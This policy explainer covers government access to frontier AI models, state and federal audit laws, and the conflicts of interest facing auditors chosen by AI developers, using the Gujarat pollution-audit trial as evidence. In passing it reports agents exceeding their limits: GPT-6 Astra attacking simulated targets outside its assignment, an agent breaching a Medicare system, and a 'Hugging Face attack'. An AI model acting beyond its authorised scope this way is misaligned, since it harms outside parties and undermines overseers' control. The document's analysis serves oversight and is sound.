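The UK's AI Security Institute is a highly capable tester and part of the government, but the UK has no frontier AI law, so the institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model or documents, report an incident, or delay a release. For example, Anthropic reportedly refused to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

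When developers do cooperate, the institute can learn things it wouldn't find in company reports. In July 2026, it ran tests in which models had internet access. A government that runs such a test can choose the task, set the limits and watch what the model does. It doesn't have to wait for a company to find misbehaviour in its own records and decide whether to disclose it.

Direct testing also lets officials follow up on what they find. When GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment, the institute could change the instructions and rerun the exercise to see whether clearer limits helped. An official with only a system card would have had to ask OpenAI to run that test and trust the result it reported.

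Internet access carries risks, as the summer's incidents show, so a government that tests agents on the open internet has to contain them as carefully as a developer should. Simulated websites, like those in the Astra exercise, avoid these risks but give the model more evidence that it is being tested.

The institute's tests reveal little about what happens inside a company. Developers might share internal records in confidence, but the British government has no right to them.

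### Who has the people to do it?

The authorities with the most expertise do not have the most power. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The American centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of the four assurance levels costs at least $1 million. At that price, CAISI's entire budget would pay for ten at most.

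The EU's AI Office is larger, with more than 140 staff, but just over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people in late July. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, but they don't replace full-time engineers.

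CAISSI's budget is less than 2% of the revenue of even the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI had to search the records of billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. Even with full access, a unit of about 40 people couldn't repeat that work for every major developer.

Hiring more people would be difficult. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays far more than universities can, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Governments face much the same competition, although the UK institute suggests that a determined government can build a strong team.

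A regulator can be useful without matching a developer's staff, because it can choose a sample of the company's claims and check those, as a tax authority does. The EU has the legal power to do this, but it needs enough skilled people to know which claims to check. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, several civil society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell asked European leaders for this capacity. They noted that the most demanding duties in the Act depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to verify claims about things like computing use and test results.

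### What each authority can see

The table shows whether each authority can find out the five things a regulator needs to know, as of December 2026. "By right" means the law entitles the authority to the information, "by courtesy" means a developer can refuse, and "not at all" means the authority has no regular way to find out. The table leaves out subpoenas and other general investigative powers because an authority needs to suspect something before it uses them. Where a cell refers to the company's account, the authority has a right to be told but no routine way to check what it is told.

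| Authority | Dangerous capabilities | Safeguards | Unsupervised behaviour | Internal use | Compliance with the company's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | By right, and it can test released models | By right, and it can test released models | By right for released models; disputed for models in testing | By right for released models; disputed for unreleased ones | By right, mainly from documents |
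| US federal government | By courtesy | By courtesy | By courtesy | Not at all | Not at all |
| California | By right, on the company's account | By right, on the company's account | Not at all, except for the gravest incidents | By right, on the company's account | By right, on the company's account |
| New York | Not at all until 2027 | Not at all until 2027 | Not at all until 2027 | Not at all until 2027 | Not at all until 2027 |
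| United Kingdom | By courtesy | By courtesy | By courtesy | Not at all | Not at all |

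## Which laws and bills would make outside audits compulsory?

Illinois is the first US state to make outside audits compulsory for frontier developers. From January 2028, the largest companies will have to hire an independent auditor every year. California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. The federal FRONTIER Act would require deeper and more frequent audits than Illinois does, but in September it was still before a House committee. Until Congress acts, the federal baseline is the voluntary White House Accord.

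### Illinois: a yearly check on compliance

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law goes a significant step beyond those of California and New York by requiring audits. The details here follow the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Accounts of the signed law by DLA Piper (2026) and other law firms match that version on the yearly audit and the starting date.

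The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to write and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An auditor could therefore examine some of the company's public claims. For example, an auditor with the private version of Anthropic's August risk report could have asked whether the public wording about the research speed-up was misleading. Anthropic could have answered that the wording was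 accurate and it had acted in good faith.

The Act requires an annual audit but doesn't link it to a model's release or set a deadline for the auditor's report. Illinois's framework requirement starts on the same day as the audit requirement, so the first auditors may have little history to examine under Illinois law. However, SB 53 has required similar frameworks since January 2026.

The company must give auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The Act doesn't mention access to staff or computer systems. This omission is odd because the auditor has to assess whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority, which seems hard to do from documents alone.

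The auditor reports to the company. The report must cover the company's internal controls, the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the requirements. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions.

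Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, but nothing in the Act clearly entitles them to one. Under the Senate's version, Illinois officials could therefore know no more about an audit than the public does.

Auditors don't need a licence, but they must show that they are competent and have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the company being audited may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

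### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

SB 813 became law on September 9, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for recognising "independent verification organisations", which will assess AI models and systems. The agency has until January 1, 2028, according to a digest of the bill published by the news organisation CalMatters.

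The scheme is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced ones for safety. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the changes in a letter to lawmakers, noting that they made clear that a developer need not hire a verifier or undergo an audit to operate in California.

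AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. A summary of the bill on CalMatters says the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering, and the public can report misconduct by registered auditors. CIO Dive adds that the law includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

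Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so neither sets a schedule for audits or provides regulators with regular audit reports. Their main value is that they could produce a supply of recognised auditors before a legislature requires companies to use them. They might also affect audits under the Illinois law. If California's definition of a covered audit is broad enough, a San Francisco company that has to comply with the Illinois law in 2029 may need to use a registered auditor.

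### The FRONTIER Act: compliance audits and licensed verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold for models as Illinois but sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Audit required |
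|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but the auditor also gets access to staff and systems. It is narrower in that it covers only the company's framework, not its other reports and statements. Companies would have to hire their first auditor within a year of the bill becoming law.

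The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill uses California's threshold for a catastrophe. If a verifier thinks a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a million deaths, the verifier would have to decide whether faster medical research and cheaper software outweigh 1,000 expected deaths. The bill doesn't explain how to make that comparison, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

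The verifier assesses internal use as well as public releases. It can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and it must disclose any material limits on that access. At least every six months, it reports simultaneously to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the company can't edit the report before officials see it. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can ask for the full report and its supporting material. The public gets a redacted copy, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that officials consider too broad.

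Because AI can change a lot in six months, the bill has faster procedures for urgent problems. If the verifier determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because a new model has unexpected abilities, it must send a further report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

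The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. These powers would clearly cover a model still in testing, whereas the European Commission's power over such models is disputed.

The bill would also make an emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When the Trump administration held back two releases in June, it published no rules for doing so. Under the bill, the companies could have demanded a hearing and seen the evidence, and Congress would have received a copy of each order within three days. Officials might avoid these requirements by giving a different reason for restricting a model.

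The federal bill would also require developers to report more incidents than the state laws do. Illinois and California count losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The federal bill has no such condition, and although it doesn't define loss of control, an agent that breaks into a government website would plausibly qualify. Under the bill's 72-hour deadline, the Commerce Department would have heard about the Medicare breach by August 15, almost four weeks before Australia did.

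### Where the bill stands, and what it would do to state laws

The bill has five sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The first compulsory report might appear about two years after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. After licensing the first verifier with room for a client, officials would have to give companies up to a year to hire one, and the first report could come six months later.

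Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed the bill's requirement for independent assessment at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate of this kind. A spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the bill as a whole.

One drawback of the bill for states is that it would stop them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three existing laws as targets: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

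The bill could also leave some months in which a developer owes neither the states nor the federal government the information that SB 53 requires today. It does not delay its ban on state laws, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way of receiving incident reports. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

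In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules. They would also keep their general legal powers, which are the basis of California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Supporters of the bill want one national standard, which Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, contrasted with a fifty-state patchwork in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far, partly because licensed verifiers can adapt as the technology changes, unlike technical standards written into law. On audits, the bill is stronger than anything a state has passed, but that advantage depends on an Under Secretary to write the rules, license the verifiers and read the reports, in a department whose existing AI testing centre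 has struggled to keep a director.

### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the Accord on September 29 promised to have outside auditors in place a year before the Illinois requirement begins. The Accord doesn't explain how to carry out an evaluation, so the companies and their assessors can decide in private contracts what to evaluate, what access the assessors get and whether the findings can be published, as OpenAI did in November. The Accord creates no legal penalty for breaking it, and it doesn't cover companies that didn't sign.

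### What happens to a company that refuses or fails

| Event | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company hires no auditor | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million a day |
| The company denies the auditor access | Probably the same, as a failure to have the required audit | Up to $1 million a day |
| The company broke its own framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million a day |
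| The framework is too weak | No penalty | The company must respond; officials can stop a model only if the risk is imminent |
| The company makes a false statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million a day for certain reports |
| The auditor makes a false statement | No penalty in the Act | A licensed verifier loses its licence |

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue under the Act, and neither the state nor the auditor can use it to stop a release. The maximum fine of $3 million is 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered. A company that skipped its first audit would risk a fine of $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a thorough audit costs. Bad publicity and the higher fine for a second offence might still persuade it to comply.

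A company that refused an audit for a year could owe $365 million in federal fines, and one that ignored an emergency order could owe $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully broke such an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

A bad finding has weaker consequences than a refusal, even under the federal bill. A company that its verifier criticizes has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the opinion goes to the Under Secretary. The bill sets no fine for a company whose response falls short, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

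### One model, from March to May

The table applies each measure separately to a hypothetical developer that is large enough to meet every threshold. The developer finishes a model on March 1, 2029, starts using it internally that day, and releases it on May 15. The table assumes that the FRONTIER Act has passed and is fully in operation.

| Measure | When an auditor would first look | What the auditor could see | When a regulator would hear from the audit |
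|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | At the next yearly audit, perhaps in early 2030 | Documents on whether the company followed its framework | Up to 30 days after the company receives the report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only if the company hires one | Whatever the contract allows | No regular report required |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly on March 1 or earlier | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Within 7 days if an earlier finding no longer holds; otherwise in the next six-monthly report |
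| White House Accord | Whenever the contract provides | Whatever the contract allows | No legal duty to report |

In Illinois, the result would depend on when the company chose to schedule its yearly audit. Suppose the auditor delivers a report at the end of February 2029, the day before the company finishes the model. The next report comes at the end of February 2030, and the company sends it to the state 30 days later. The state would first see an auditor's findings about the model about 13 months after staff began using it and more than ten months after its release. If the audit were in April instead, the auditor could examine the internal use as it happened.

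The company would send Illinois a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use by about the end of May, and it would have to publish its report on the model by the release date. The state would have no independent check on either document until the audit, which would come much later.

The FRONTIER Act could produce a much better result. Suppose the verifier tests the new model in March and finds that it gives far more help with biological weapons than the last one, and that the company's filter misses many such requests. On March 20, the verifier determines that its previous favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary hears by March 27, seven weeks before the planned release. The company has to respond to the verifier within a week and to the Under Secretary by April 17, so officials would know about the problem and the proposed fix four weeks before the release.

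But the bill doesn't require the verifier to test the model before release. If the verifier reported in February and spends the spring examining the company's security, its next report might not come until late August, more than three months after the release. The Under Secretary could order an earlier assessment, but would first need to know that the model existed and gave reason for concern.

### What the case exposes

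None of these measures requires an outsider to examine or approve a model before its release. In Illinois, a developer that released a model every three weeks would release about 17 between audits. That pace is plausible, given how soon OpenAI released smaller models after GPT-6 Astra.

A yearly audit can still be useful at that speed if it examines the company's release procedure. If an auditor samples four of the 17 releases and finds that staff skipped a required test in two of them, that is evidence that staff may have skipped tests in the other 13 too. The audit comes too late to stop any of those releases, but it could improve the next year's. Auditing every model separately would take far more people and still wouldn't show how the company usually handles releases.

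A more serious weakness of the Illinois law is that the company writes much of the standard it has to meet. The company's framework must describe how it approaches each of the ten subjects, but the Act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no minimum for how well a safeguard must work. For example, an Illinois auditor would have no reason to check the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy, even if they mattered more than the company's own commitments.

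The fines may make this worse. A company can owe up to $1 million for breaking its framework but nothing for writing a vague one, so its lawyers have a good reason to remove precise promises. Illinois does require a company to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so the public can at least see when promises are removed. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and requiring the largest companies to get a verifier's opinion on whether theirs are adequate.

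Developers with little revenue could avoid both kinds of audit. A company that spent $10 billion on a powerful model, used it only for its own research and sold nothing would fall below the revenue thresholds in Illinois and in the federal bill. It would still have to report critical safety incidents under either, and the federal government could issue an emergency order against it. But no auditor would have to examine the company, even though all its use of the model would be internal. Congress could close this gap by making spending alone enough to trigger an audit.

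### Cost, delay and leaked secrets

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the companies covered. The smallest company in the federal bill's "large" group might average only $17 million a year in revenue, but it would spend more than $300 million a year on AI. A basic audit would cost less than 0.2% of that spending, even at Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate of $600,000.

That estimate could be too low if auditors run AI models heavily. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided that access for free. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger problem than money. BSA called California's plan for verifiers premature, and a sudden demand for audits could produce many poor ones. Illinois has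 given auditors until 2028 to prepare, and the federal bill would require a yearly government report on whether there are enough licensed verifiers.

Companies also worry about paying for overlapping audits in several states. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds used in California and New York. Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports were at least as strict. If other states copied that clause, a company could satisfy all of them with one sufficiently strict federal audit, and Congress wouldn't have to override their laws.

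These measures don't make companies wait for an auditor before releasing a model, so the objection that audits delay useful products has little force against them. It would be a stronger objection to a law that required testing before release, but even then the delay could be small. The imaginary company used its model internally for more than 50 working days before the launch. The AEF-1 standard recommends 20 working days for an assessment, which would fit into that period if the auditor received the model when the staff did, although later changes to the model would need another check.

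The Secretary could issue an emergency order without warning if the danger seemed too urgent, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until a final order followed. A mistaken order could delay a company by 45 days in a market where competitors release new models every few weeks. The company could apply for a hearing within ten days and get a decision within another 30, and the Secretary would have to justify the order. This is a reasonable safeguard if the Secretary's staff can judge the technical evidence.

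Leaks, whether deliberate or the result of hacking, are a harder problem. Both Illinois and the federal bill let companies redact trade secrets from published reports, and both exempt sensitive audit material the government holds from public-records requests. Companies can also control how auditors handle documents. Illinois lets them ban note-taking altogether, which might be sensible for a page describing a new training method but would make it very hard to compare a year of safety decisions. The federal bill has a better rule for licensed verifiers because it requires restrictions to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets. A company could keep its most valuable files in a secure room and still let the verifier take notes on everything else.

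## Can auditors chosen by the companies they audit be trusted?

Auditors chosen by the companies they audit can't be trusted without safeguards that most AI assessments still lack. Economists checked pollution audits that factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had paid for and found that 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. When the economists then assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their work, these false readings became about 80% less common. AI developers also choose their own assessors, but the Gujarat reform would be hard to copy because there are few developers to audit and no agreed measure of whether a model is safe.

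### How the conflict arises

A developer that wants an outside assessment picks the assessor, and can pass over anyone known for harsh reports. If the assessor is a business, the developer may also pay its fee. The developer decides which models, records and staff the assessor can see, and whether to invite the same assessor back for the next model.

The AEF-1 standard already bans paying auditors for good results, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still suspect that future work or access depends on a favourable report. Even unpaid assessors feel this pressure, as METR's investigators acknowledged in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

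Assessors also have a reason to be tough, because a developer that wants to reassure customers and officials gains little from an assessor known for leniency. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, and in October Anthropic gave it close to employee-level access. An assessor can therefore criticise a developer and still get access, but in this case the access depended on Anthropic's decision.

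### Who pays the assessors

METR relies on donations. It announced about $17 million from a group of donors in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), part of a $38 million package for work with the research organisation RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, according to NPR, but it uses the companies' models for free. METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". In the Hugging Face investigation, the free use was worth about as much as a basic audit.

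METR also disclosed personal ties, so readers can allow for them. It works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

Accenture, one of Anthropic's outside assessors, has a more direct conflict. NPR found that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt the company's AI tools. An alarming assessment could put off the customers Accenture is trying to win. Neither company's press release mentioned this conflict. Brundage and colleagues want a strict separation between auditing and consulting, which this arrangement doesn't provide.

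People writing the rules for auditors also have ties to the AI industry. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes auditing but doesn't plan to sell audits. It had raised $7.5 million by January (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The donors Brundage lists in *The Launch of AVERI* include a specialist AI insurer and some current and former employees of frontier developers. No single donor provides most of the money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two other companies offered AVERI free use of their models.

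### A small field with few clients

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of them are tiny. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 people in January 2026, so the six people it agreed to send to OpenAI would have been at least 30% of its staff.

Developers can hire away the best auditors because they pay far more. The remaining experts often know people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that expertise will "probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed". Excluding everyone with such ties could leave too few people to do the work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest barring the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit and requiring everyone else to disclose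 theirs. A recent employee of a developer could contribute as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question.

The small number of frontier AI companies also makes it hard for auditors to be independent. In other industries, independence rules often consider an auditor too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose fees came equally from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would get 20% from each, which is above either limit. It could take on clients outside frontier AI, or the limit could be higher, but a higher limit would allow more of the dependence the rule is meant to prevent.

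### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, the regulator had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its pollution and reported the results to the plant and the regulator.

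The old system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

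The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits would get a re-check.
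4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The table compares the two systems. The third row covers only airborne particles, and the other rows cover all the pollutants.

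| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Audit readings just under the limit (re-check readings in brackets) | 73% (19%) | 39% (14%) |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors apparently made up figures that showed narrow compliance. The new system greatly reduced this but did not end it, since audit readings still clustered just under the limit more than the re-check readings did.

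The improvement doesn't seem to come from using better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the new system. Comparing these firms' readings directly with re-checks also suggested this, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. Still, the trial suggests that the same auditors can be honest or dishonest depending on who hires them and who checks their work.

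Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear effect on air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants influenced the average, and limiting the weight of their readings cut the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

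Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

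Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They tested the parts of the reform together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. But auditors' readings rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped. The researchers also warn that auditors and the people re-checking their work might have begun to collude if the scheme had run longer than two years.

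Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

### How far the comparison with Gujarat holds

AI auditors face the same temptation, because their clients can look for a more agreeable auditor. The Gujarat case also suggests that certifying and rotating auditors is not enough, since Gujarat did both when 29% of readings were false.

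Pollution audits and AI audits differ most in what they measure. A second engineer can take another sample from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree because one gave it better tools or more time. Without an agreed standard, a regulator can't easily tell an auditor's lie from a reasonable difference in method.

Random re-checks also work best on auditors with many clients. Suppose an auditor in Gujarat falsified the readings from ten visits, each with a one-in-five chance of a re-check. The chance of at least one re-check would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. At the same re-check rate, an AI auditor with three clients a year who falsified all three audits would have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8^3) of at least one re-check. Inspectors could solve this problem by re-checking individual tests and interviews within every audit.

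Auditing AI companies also takes longer to learn than auditing industrial plants. An auditor in Gujarat spent about a day at a plant on each visit, while METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to understand a client.

### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade the risk of loans and other debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid agencies to rate the bundles. If an employee at one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, gives this account in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Scholl adds that the agencies had government approval, and that the penalties came about a decade later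 and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

Research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that business interests affected credit ratings. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

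AI auditors could easily face the same pressure, since outsiders would bear most of the harm from a bad assessment. The pressure might even be greater in AI, where losing one developer could cost an auditor a fifth of its income. Overly lenient auditors would also be harder to identify. Investors eventually learned which loans had failed, but a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe will probably never cause one, so an auditor that wrongly approved such a model would rarely be found out.

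### Accountants and the board that inspects them

Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but since 2002 the United States has had a body that checks the accountants' work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. Before that, the profession had largely policed itself. The board is a private non-profit that decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

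The reform still let companies choose their auditors. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator argued for forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. The board therefore makes it riskier to do a bad audit, but doesn't remove the auditor's main reason to please the client.

The penalties can also be small. Clients abandoned Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, but Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a $745,000 fine.

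An inspection board for AI auditors could check whether they ran the tests they claimed, read the records and disclosed their conflicts of interest. It would have more trouble judging whether they chose the right tests. The PCAOB can compare an audit with detailed professional standards, but AI auditors have only the minimum conditions in AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard".

### Licensed private verifiers

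In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market of licensed private regulators. Fathom promotes a similar scheme. According to Scholl, the government in Fathom's scheme sets the level of safety developers must achieve and licenses private organisations as verifiers to check whether they have achieved it. Developers can choose whether to take part, and those that win a verifier's approval gain partial protection from certain lawsuits. The government can revoke the licence of a verifier that fails to ensure the required level of safety.

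Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from politics. Specialists would establish how safe a model is, while elected officials would decide how safe it has to be. Supporters also expect verifiers to compete by finding better ways to measure safety, which could matter a lot in a field where tests go out of date quickly.

Scholl replies that verifiers will compete on speed and cost instead, because developers want quick, cheap approval and a verifier that does more than the legal minimum will lose business. Buyers of a building usually want strict fire inspections because they would suffer the damage from a fire, but buyers of AI would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so they may prefer a lenient verifier if it means better features sooner. Scholl also doubts that specialists can keep facts out of politics, and points out that evidence that vaccines are safe has not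 protected them from political fights.

Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, but according to Scholl, a Fathom verifier's only serious sanction would be to drop the client, which would mean losing its own fee.

Scholl's argument is strongest when the government sets vague standards and rarely checks the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that verifiers report directly to officials would make leniency easier to spot. But the company would still hire the verifier, so his objection wouldn't disappear.

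He also points out that assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science. A partial answer may come from Gujarat, where auditors couldn't compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate. An AI regulator could pay a verifier a bonus when a second team finds no serious jailbreak that the verifier missed. That could improve the testing of safeguards, but it wouldn't work for estimates of very rare catastrophes.

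### An official body to inspect the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a version of the PCAOB for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors and punish those who do poor work. Governments would approve its standards, but it would be a non-profit outside the civil service so that it could pay specialists more than a government can. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

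They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the body's board members so that no single country controls it. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would need to hold a significant share of the seats. Until governments pass the necessary laws, insurers, investors and large customers could press developers to accept credible audits.

A country could combine this plan with licensed verifiers by having a public body inspect the private verifiers. Supporters of the two approaches are already connected, since Fathom helps fund AVERI and Hadfield advises it. But the public body would need people who understand frontier AI as well as the auditors do, and it would recruit them from the same small field.

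### Government examiners

Governments could also examine developers directly, so that developers would neither pay nor choose their examiners. Gujarat provides evidence on this too. Its High Court had introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to have failed. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when the researchers hired recently retired staff of the regulator to inspect plants more often.

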